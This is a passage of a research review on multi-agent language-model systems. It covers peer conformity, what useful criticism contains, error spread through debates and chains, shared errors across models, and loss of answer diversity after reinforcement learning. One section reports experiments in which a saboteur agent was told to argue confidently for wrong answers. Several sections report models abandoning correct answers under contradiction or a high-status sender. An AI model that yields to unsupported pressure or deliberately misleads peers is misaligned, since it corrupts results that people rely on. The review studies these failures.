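| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Own group, with reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

Models followed their own group more and other groups less, although the labels gave no information about who was right. The exception was human majorities, which models followed about as often as unlabeled ones. The meaningless color labels produced the largest drop, with models following the other color only 4.2% of the time. Models were also more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group when an outsider gave the correct answer.

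Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabeled peers by half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels. The majority was never correct in this experiment, so lower conformity may again mean that the models were less receptive to peers in general, including correct ones. In a group that mixes models from different companies, hiding the models' names from each other could keep them from discounting a correction because of its source.

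### What criticism has to contain

A contradiction is evidence only if the critic contradicts wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose that a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, an objection changes the odds to

$$\frac{4\times0.3}{1\times0.9}=\frac{4}{3},$$

or a probability of 57%. If the critic objects to everything, the probability stays at 80%. An agent that doesn't know its critic's record cannot tell how much weight the objection deserves.

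*Not One Belief* (2026) tested models on questions with short factual answers and found that empty challenges made them abandon correct answers but did not get them to fix wrong ones. An empty challenge can still help if it prompts a model to do work that it can check. When Huang and Zhang challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on arithmetic, it often recalculated, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without any visible calculation, and when given a contrary opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

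Useful criticism therefore gives the other agent something to check, such as a faulty step, a conflicting fact or a failed test. In the treasure chest example, "twice 140 is 280, not 245" identifies an error that anyone can confirm, whereas "your total is wrong" only contradicts the answer. Expressing confidence is no substitute for something to check, and peers who said they were "absolutely certain" persuaded Hussain and Nielbo's models less often than peers who simply stated an answer. Peers who added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation" were slightly more persuasive on MMLU, although this gave the models nothing to verify.

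A detailed argument can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete derivations as its own earlier answers, some correct and some with one corrupted step. Under two kinds of challenge, it overturned the flawed derivations in 57% and 38% of replies and the correct ones in only 6% and 4%, so it could often tell them apart. But it defended wrong answers more often when a flawed derivation supported them than when it had given only the result. A critic should therefore point to the step it disputes and show how to check it, so that the other agent can test the objection without trusting either side.

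## How one agent's error spreads through a group

When an agent accepts a wrong answer, the error can spread through a debate if other agents adopt it, or through a workflow where each agent builds on the previous one's output, unless a later agent notices it. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer without a reasoning trace. Only two of the five main studies clearly include reasoning models. One adds a reasoning model to a panel as an outside member, and the other pools results from several models.

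### A panel with a saboteur

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, placed a deliberately misleading agent in panels of three. The agents answered alone, then read each other's responses and revised their own four times. For each question, the researchers altered the correct answer to get a plausible wrong one and told the misleading agent to commit to it, give brief reasons and express no doubt. This agent had the same length limit as the others.

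They compared three panels:

- a clean panel of three honest copies of one model;
- a contaminated panel, in which one of the three copies was the saboteur;
- a contaminated panel in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, replaced one of the two honest copies.

The copies were of Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model. The questions were difficult competition mathematics (MATH-hard) and science problems (SciBench). In the table, accuracy is the honest members' average after the first revision. Of the questions that every honest member first answered correctly, "right answers lost" is the share that at least one of them got wrong by the end of the debate.

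| Copies and questions | Measure | Clean | Saboteur | Saboteur and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | Accuracy | 42.1% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| | Right answers lost | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | Accuracy | 75.5% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| | Right answers lost | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | Accuracy | 70.3% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| | Right answers lost | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

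The saboteur more than doubled the losses among the Llama copies but had almost no net effect on GPT-4.1 in mathematics. Many individual GPT-4.1 answers still differed between the two panels. When Nilayam and colleagues matched them, 78 ended right only in the clean panel and 78 only in the contaminated one. In some debates, the saboteur's fixed answer kept the other agents from correcting a mistake. In others, its presence seems to have stopped them from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

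Replacing an honest copy with gpt-oss-120b reduced the losses in all three settings. But the rise in accuracy from 40.6% to 76.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the second figure includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers. If that model were right 95% of the time, for example, and the remaining Llama copy stayed at 42%, their average would already be 68.5%.

### When the newcomer is the saboteur

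In a second comparison, which is more informative about the original members, the researchers replaced one copy in a clean panel with a different model that was either honest or instructed to mislead. The scores appear to cover only the two remaining copies, since the panels in each row began at nearly the same accuracy.

| Accuracy after the last round | Three copies | Honest newcomer | Misleading newcomer |
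|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The newcomer was gpt-oss-120b in the first two rows and a small Gemma model in the third. An honest newcomer raised the accuracy of the larger Llama copies by 29 points, and a misleading one lowered it by 20.

Nilayam and colleagues define the "replacement cost" as the harm done when a newcomer is misleading rather than honest. They calculate it from the harmful-revision rate, the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. For the larger Llama, this rate was 89.1% in the panel of three copies, 35.2% with the honest newcomer and 90.0% with the misleading one. The replacement cost was therefore 54.8 points (90.0 − 35.2), compared with 16.9 for GPT-4.1 and 11.9 for the small models.

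They also calculate how likely a newcomer must be to mislead before adding it becomes a bad bet. If an honest newcomer lowers the harmful-revision rate by $b$ and a misleading one raises it by $p$, the break-even probability is

$$q^* = \frac{b}{b+p} = \frac{53.9}{53.9+0.9} = 98.4\%.$$

This figure is far too reassuring, because the harmful-revision rate doesn't measure how often agents change their answers. With the misleading newcomer, the Llama copies changed 44.2% of their answers in the first revision instead of 12.3%. The rate barely moved, because about nine in ten changes ended in a wrong answer in both cases, but harmful changes rose from 11.0% of all answers to 39.8%. Applying the same formula to final accuracy gives 29.3/(29.3 + 20.0), or 59%. The threshold then falls from 76.5% to 34% for the small models and rises from 87.6% to 96% for GPT-4.1.

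The experiments also don't establish that the added model helped because it was different. On difficult mathematics, gpt-oss-120b is much stronger than Llama-3.1-70B, and it comes from the same company as GPT-4.1. Separating the effect of difference from that of ability would require adding a different model of equal ability, or a stronger model from the same family.

The quality of the saboteur's argument made little difference. Panels of GPT-4.1 lost 7.5% of their right answers to a bare wrong answer, 5.4% to a confident assertion, 5.8% to a brief rationale and 10.0% to an elaborate false derivation, with no consistent trend. Hao and colleagues had found that a plausible argument misled models most often, but mathematical errors may be easier to check, and 100 questions per version is too few to detect a modest difference.

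Designers of distributed computer systems have long dealt with participants that send false messages, a problem they call Byzantine faults. Nilayam and colleagues cite projects that adapt these methods to language models by weighting agents according to trust or by requiring a threshold of agreement. The analogy is imperfect because an honest language model can adopt a saboteur's answer and then count toward the threshold, whereas a working computer in a conventional system does not start malfunctioning because it received a false message. A threshold rule is safer if it counts the answers that agents gave before they read each other's.

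### Honest mistakes in groups of unequal strength

Errors also spread in groups with no saboteur. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, none of them a reasoning model. Mistral was the weakest, scoring 34.2% alone on grade-school mathematics, compared with 76.4% for Llama and 93.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Groups of three voted, debated for two rounds and voted again. The researchers used 100 questions per benchmark and repeated each test with five random samples.

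| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |

The group with two Llama copies and one Mistral lost about seven to eight points on every benchmark, even though the stronger model had the majority. Suppose both Llama copies start with the right answer and Mistral starts with a wrong one. The first vote is right by two to one, but if either Llama copy adopts Mistral's answer, the second vote is wrong by the same margin. Wynn and colleagues report that agents often switched from right to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed reasoning instead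 of challenging it.

Mistral was responsible for only part of the loss, because three Llama copies debating among themselves also lost three to four points, about half as much. In the groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, scores changed by at most about two points, which is within their uncertainty. The evidence that a weak minority can drag down a strong majority is therefore good for Llama but thin for GPT-4o-mini. Some other mixed groups gained from debate.

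A reasoning model might be better at resisting a weaker peer's mistakes. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on MMLU-Hard, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode rarely gave up a right answer. However, its peers were copies of itself, so that result does not show how it would respond to a weaker model.

### A chain of three agents

An agent in a workflow may never see the original evidence, which makes it less likely to catch a mistake. Suppose a researcher agent collects facts, an analyst draws a conclusion from them, and a writer produces the final report. The following rates are invented for illustration.

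| Agent | Passes on an error it receives | Corrects it | Adds an error to correct input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | – | – | 20% |
| Analyst | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Writer | 80% | 20% | 5% |

If $e_{k-1}$ is the probability that an agent receives wrong input, $p_k$ the rate at which it passes errors on and $a_k$ the rate at which it adds them, then its output is wrong with probability

$$e_k = p_k\,e_{k-1} + a_k\,(1-e_{k-1}).$$

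The researcher is wrong 20% of the time. The analyst is wrong 70% of the time when the researcher is wrong and 5% of the time when the researcher is right, so its overall error rate is 18% (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80). The writer is wrong 80% of the time when the analyst is wrong and 5% of the time when the analyst is right, so its overall error rate is 18.5% (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.82). The chain is slightly more accurate than its first agent because the analyst and writer together correct more errors than they introduce.

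This average is a poor measure of a particular mistake's effect. The final report is wrong 57.5% of the time if the researcher is wrong, and 8.75% of the time if the researcher is right. The difference of 48.75 percentage points is the product of 0.7 − 0.05 for the analyst and 0.8 − 0.05 for the writer. An error that starts with the analyst raises the final error rate by 75 points, because only the writer can still correct it.

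In this chain, better checking by the writer would reduce errors more than better checking by the analyst. If the analyst corrected 60% of errors instead of 30%, the final error rate would fall from 18.5% to 14.0%. Raising the writer's correction rate by the same 30 points would lower it to 13.1%, because the writer can catch both the researcher's errors and the analyst's.

The calculation assumes that each agent's rates are the same for every error. This is doubtful when all three agents are copies of one model, because the analyst will probably share the researcher's misconceptions. Mistakes that experimenters plant may therefore be easier to correct than the ones models make themselves.

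### Predicting the damage from local measurements

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed version of such a calculation, called REPA. It uses measurements of the individual agents to predict how strongly a planted error will change a system's final output. The method has four steps.

1. Run the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error, such as a changed date or name.
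2. Have another model compare the two runs. At every agent, it scores how much the input changed and how much the output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
3. Use many such pairs to estimate two matrices (tables of multipliers) for each agent. The first, $A$, describes how changes in the source and in other agents' messages combine into a change in this agent's input. The second, $M$, describes how the change in input becomes a change in output.
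4. For a new planted error, measure only the change where it enters, then multiply through the workflow in order.

For a chain of three agents, the last step is

$$\hat{y} = M_3A_3\,M_2A_2\,M_1A_1\,z,$$

where $z$ holds the four scores at the point of entry and $\hat{y}$ the four predicted scores for the final output. With more than one path through the workflow, REPA adds up the contributions of all the paths. The matrices also allow one kind of error to become another, as when an agent that receives a wrong date invents an explanation for it.

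Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, including a chain, a vote and a debate. They used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and two Qwen3.5 models with thinking turned off. Across experimental conditions, REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, where 1 would mean it put the conditions in exactly the right order. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without modeling the agents between them, averaged 0.47.

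REPA was much better at ranking than at predicting sizes. Its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. The comparison also gave REPA an advantage, because REPA takes account of where the error entered the workflow, whereas the direct regression pooled errors from different entry points. A separate regression for each entry point would have been a stronger test. The model that scored the changes received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence, so its scores were not fully blind.

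The scores measure changes in content, which need not make the final answer wrong. To measure the effect on accuracy, the team planted factual errors in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, averaged over the six workflows, when the error was in material that all the agents received, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached a single agent. The groups could usually cope with one misinformed agent, but a shared false document gave every agent the same error, much as shared training can. A designer who wants agents to check each other should therefore give them separate ways to get the evidence.

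REPA can also help find the agent at fault. The agent whose work deteriorates most may have received bad input, so the method subtracts the decline that earlier agents would explain and selects the agent with the largest remaining decline. In a test with one disabled agent, it identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. The disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is easier to recognize than a subtle mistake.

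### What the factor of 17 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a group with a lead agent limits this to 4.4 times. Readers could easily take the first figure to mean that independent agents are wrong 17 times as often as one agent, and the paper's first version did define error amplification as a ratio of failure rates.

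The study's results rule out that reading. A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average, which means it failed 53.4% of the time, so even a group that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The revised version, from April 2026, separates two measures. The task-level factor compares failure rates and is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which use the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. "Coordination failure" must have a broad meaning here, because the independent agents, which have the highest factor, never communicate.

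The next table compares the trace-level factor with average success rates. The last column shows ratios calculated from those rates, most of them even smaller than the reported task-level factor.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Trace-level factor | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, answers combined | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
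| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Lead agent with three others | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Lead agent plus exchanges among the others | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The trace-level factor is a poor guide to accuracy. Debating agents had a higher factor than agents under a lead agent, but also a slightly higher success rate. The first version of the study reported that amplification did more harm in tasks with many tools, but that relationship was no longer statistically significant after the team added two benchmarks. Each arrangement also has one fixed factor for all benchmarks, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

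Breaking errors down by type shows more clearly what checking achieves. The rate of forgetting or omitting earlier information was 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for debating agents and 8.3% with a lead agent. Contradictions followed the same order. The rate of accumulated numerical errors was 20.9% to 24.1% for a single agent. It fell to 18.3% with debate or a lead agent, but rose to 26.4% when a lead agent was combined with exchanges among the other agents. This combined arrangement also had the most misunderstandings and conflicts over the division of work, at 12.4%.

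So agents that review each other's work catch some errors, but more communication also creates new opportunities for mistakes. The models included the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the amplification factors are not broken down by model. How poorly independent agents perform may depend on the model. In later tests on a web research benchmark, groups of independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, in relative terms, but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

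### Influence without competence

Whether a group spreads errors or corrections also depends on which agents have the most influence. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) varied this influence, using open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The agents first answered alone, then exchanged messages over several rounds. The messages contained evidence and signs of the sender's status, such as confidence, reputation or seniority. The researchers could change an agent's status without changing its ability.

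They describe each group by the rank correlation between its members' influence and their competence. It is +1 if the agents rank in the same order on both, and −1 if the order is reversed. This correlation can affect the group's accuracy. Suppose that three agents make independent errors and are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 74.4% of the time, compared with 80% for a group that always follows the best agent and 60% for one that always follows a weaker agent.

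In the experiments, mixing different models without organizing their influence produced only modest and inconsistent gains. Accuracy improved considerably more when the more competent agents had more influence, and it fell with repeated interaction when the less competent agents had the most. The group could then also lose its initial differences of opinion, including the useful ones. The results were similar in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out tasks step by step.

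Das and Roy then changed only the sender's status. Agents gave the same evidence more weight when it came from a high-status sender, especially when the evidence was weak or wrong. This is especially harmful to a group because good evidence can persuade without status.

The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy with a rule that made agents give less weight to another agent's status when the evidence pointed the other way. Unlike an instruction to be more stubborn, this rule lets agents accept well-supported corrections, but it requires them to recognize good evidence. A designer who appoints one agent as the senior expert should therefore first check that it is more accurate than the others on the task.

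## Different models that fail on the same questions

Agents can also make the same mistakes without reading each other's messages. If every model shares a misconception, a vote or a judge can only choose among wrong answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens, using up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen left out variants that work only in a thinking mode, but some of the remaining models reason privately before they answer.

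### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Some systems can only return an answer that one of their models gave. They might take a majority vote, use a router (a program that picks one model for each question), or switch to a stronger model when a cheaper one's confidence appears low. All of these methods fail on a question that every model gets wrong. The share of such questions is the co-failure rate, β, so the system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, the group's oracle accuracy.

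If the best single model has an error rate of $e$, its accuracy is $1-e$, and the most that a system can gain over it is

$$(1-\beta)-(1-e)=e-\beta.$$

Choosing among several models' answers can improve on the best model only on questions that the best model gets wrong and another model gets right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best of 15 models was right on 85.0% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.0%. At least one other model was right on the remaining 12.0%, so choosing among the answers could raise accuracy by at most 12 points, to 97.0%.

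| Questions | Models | Best model | All wrong (β) | Oracle accuracy | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks (480) | 15 | 92.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 4.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro (200) | 15 | 85.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 points |
| MATH-500 (330) | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% | 11.2 points |
| Competitive programming (63) | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% | 9.6 points |
| GPQA, multiple choice (130) | 52 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% | 15.4 points |

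Anyone with graded answers from each model can calculate this limit before building the system. The limit doesn't apply to a debate or team that produces an answer none of its members gave at first.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal β

Researchers usually measure the overlap between models' errors by averaging the error correlation over all pairs of models. Chen proves that these pairwise correlations do not determine β for groups of three or more models.

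If models A, B and C are each wrong on half the questions and the errors of any two are independent, all three pairwise correlations are 0. A and B are then both wrong on 25% of the questions, but the correlations don't determine how often C is also wrong on those questions.

| When C is wrong | All three wrong | Oracle accuracy | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B is wrong | 0% | 100% | 25% |
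| Half the time, whatever A and B do | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| When A and B are both right or both wrong | 25% | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, C is right whenever A and B both fail, so the three never fail together. In the last row, C fails whenever A and B both fail. The majority vote does worst in the first row, where the ceiling is highest, because exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions and outvote the third. β limits what a perfect selector could achieve, but it is a poor predictor of how well a vote will do.

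### Seventeen mathematics problems

Chen tested how far correlations mislead in practice, using 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that all 67 models had answered. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, which gives a β of 5.2%. Chen then predicted β from the correlations with a standard statistical model, in which a question's hidden difficulty raises or lowers every model's chance of error together. The prediction was 2.1%, or 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair of models. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 3.4.

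The discrepancy grew with the size of the group, from none for pairs to 2.5 times for the full pool. A simple example shows why. Suppose that 5% of questions defeat every model, and that on the rest each model is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. With $m$ models,

$$\beta = 0.05 + 0.95\times 0.2^m.$$

The share of questions that every model gets wrong is 8.8% for two models and 5.03% for five, and it never falls below 5%, however many models are added. A prediction based on hidden difficulty matches the rate for two models but keeps falling toward zero as the group grows, because it includes no questions that every model is certain to get wrong.

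With only 17 joint failures, the true β could plausibly lie anywhere between 3.0% and 8.1%. The test conditions may also have inflated the estimate. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 97.3% on MATH-500, missing about 14 of the 500 problems, whereas every model in Chen's pool missed the same 17 of 330. Some of these joint failures therefore probably come from leaving out thinking variants, from output limits or from strict answer matching. A group of reasoning models with higher output limits should have a higher accuracy ceiling.

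### The same science questions without the options

On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the answer format changed β considerably. With four options per question, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, which five other models graded by majority vote. All 18 were wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7%.

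The value of β depends on how many of the five graders had to accept an answer. It was 24.1% when all five had to and 3.8% when one was enough. It was above zero under every rule, so removing the options did expose joint failures.

Guessing explains much of the difference. A random guesser misses a four-option question 75% of the time, but 18 independent guessers all miss it only 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸), so their oracle accuracy would be 99.4% without any knowledge of science. High oracle accuracy on a multiple-choice test can therefore reflect lucky guesses, which no selector could distinguish from answers based on knowledge.

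### Routers and votes below the ceiling

Chen tested four routers on the mix of easier benchmarks. A simple classifier, trained on the wording of the questions, scored 90.6% on questions it had not seen, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. This improvement was 9% of the possible gain and was not statistically significant. Two stronger classifiers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, received a description of every model's strengths but sent every question to the same model and gained nothing.

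Chen concludes that a question's wording carries little information about which model will answer it correctly. Routing also did worse than the best single model on MMLU-Pro, where there was more to gain. But Chen trained the routers on only a few hundred questions, and trained none on the mathematics, programming or GPQA questions.

Voting was worse still when the models differed in ability. Across all 455 trios of the 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on the easier mix. But in a group of six models with similar accuracies, between 74% and 86.5%, votes among three different models beat votes among three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples.

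A benchmark of Colombian law shows a similar gap between majority voting and the oracle. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the oracle score. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so wrong votes were often concentrated on one option.

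The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points more accurate than the average one. Voting can therefore protect a user who has no good way of choosing a model. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

The paper also says that the collective "knows" the answer and that no voting rule recovers it. The oracle figure is weak evidence for this, since 15 random guessers would reach 98.7%. On 22 questions only one to three models were right, which could easily be luck. At least four models were right on 91.1% of the questions, hardly more than the best model got right alone. A judge that can recognize a correct minority answer might close part of the gap, but probably much less than all 14 points.

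Some joint failures also reflect problems with the questions rather than the models. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one referred to a document that the models did not receive, and the researchers describe the other two as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine.

### Stronger models share more errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors tend to become more alike as the models improve. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13%.

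Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by 2.2 points on the first leaderboard. Accuracy made a larger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

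Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two strong models that both find the true answer will count as sharing an error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their answers marked wrong. The study shows that accurate models converge on the same answers, but some of those answers may be correct.

Choosing models from different developers reduces error correlation, though it may do little about joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with error correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

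$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Pairing a model with one from another company helps little if the second model is less accurate. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

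Larger panels soon stop adding much information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective team size was

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. But an answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

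In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges that checked labels for products sold online outperformed every individual judge, even though its effective size was about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

### How reinforcement learning can narrow a model

Copies of one model depend on random sampling for variety, and the training that produces reasoning models can reduce that variety. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards all correct solutions equally, but it can reinforce only the solutions that appear among the model's attempts. Suppose a puzzle has two correct methods, and the model uses one in 50% of its attempts and the other in 2%. In a batch of 16 attempts, the first method appears about eight times, while 72% of such batches don't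 include the second at all. Training makes the first method more likely, so the second appears even less often in later batches.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to measure this. Its problems have several correct solutions that a program can tell apart, such as different ways to color a graph so that no two connected points match. If a model's correct answers fall on solution $c$ with probability $q_c$, the chance that two of them are different solutions is

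$$1-\sum_c q_c^2.$$

A model that gives one coloring 90% of the time and another 10% of the time scores 0.18.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of problem, and this measure fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the algorithm.

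Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also gave highly concentrated answers. GPT-5.6 Sol colored graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem missed most of the known solutions in several domains, and found less than 2% of them in Python. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not test these models as they were before reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that this training caused the concentration.

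When a model's answers become less varied, a group of its copies solves fewer problems if the model's preferred approach is wrong and it no longer tries alternatives. Repeating a correct answer does not reduce accuracy. Researchers look for the loss by comparing accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, which is the oracle accuracy of a group of copies.

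| Model and stages compared | One attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, epoch 5 to epoch 20 | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% (256 attempts) |
| Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, step 50 to step 275 | 5.1% → 28.5% | 59.6% → 38.5% (256 attempts) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after reinforcement learning | 37.9% → 51.0% | 75.4% → 76.0% (64 attempts) |
| Olmo 3 7B, after imitation and after all training | 44.7% → 61.3% | 78.1% → 82.8% (64 attempts) |

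The first row comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, and the other rows come from Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar decline for Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), Yue and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2025 across several algorithms, model families and types of task.

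The difference between the two columns is the most that copies could gain over one attempt if a perfect selector chose among their answers. It shrank in all four rows, from 54.5 points to 10 on Countdown and from 33.4 to 21.5 for Olmo 3. A well-trained model therefore has less to gain from repeated sampling, even when training has not reduced its coverage, because its first attempt is right more often.

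Because a program can list every solution to a Countdown problem, Zhou and Li could also find where the alternatives disappear. Most of the change occurred before the first arithmetic operation. The trained model could still carry out solutions that it rarely started. It completed a solution with a particular opening in only 1.8% of attempts when left to itself, but in 21.2% when the researchers supplied that opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *".

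Asking the model for a different method raised the share of known solutions it found by only 1.4 percentage points. Dividing the attempts evenly among workable openings raised it by 7.7 points over ordinary resampling with the same token limit, although a program had to supply the openings. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models together covered more solutions than either did alone.

### Evidence against a general narrowing

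The last two rows of the table show that reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage. Olmo 3, whose developers published its intermediate versions, first learned to imitate written solutions, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning. At the end, it solved more problems both with one attempt and with 64, and the variety of its first calculations had hardly changed.

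Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the same family of models through post-training and found that imitation caused most of the loss of variety. The thinking version lost 62% of the original model's variety when it learned from traces by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning then restored 4 points. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety but scored only 50% to 61% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 93% for the thinking version.

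Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and compared the meaning of the final answers, while Zhou and Li looked at the calculations inside the traces. This difference may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about imitation, since a model can reach similar answers through varied calculations.

When copies of a model give similar answers, a majority vote can correct few of their errors. Voting over 16 samples raised the thinking version's score on grade-school mathematics by 0.4 points and the original model's by 24. Part of this difference is due to the thinking version's high accuracy, which left it at most seven points to gain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every version less accurate.

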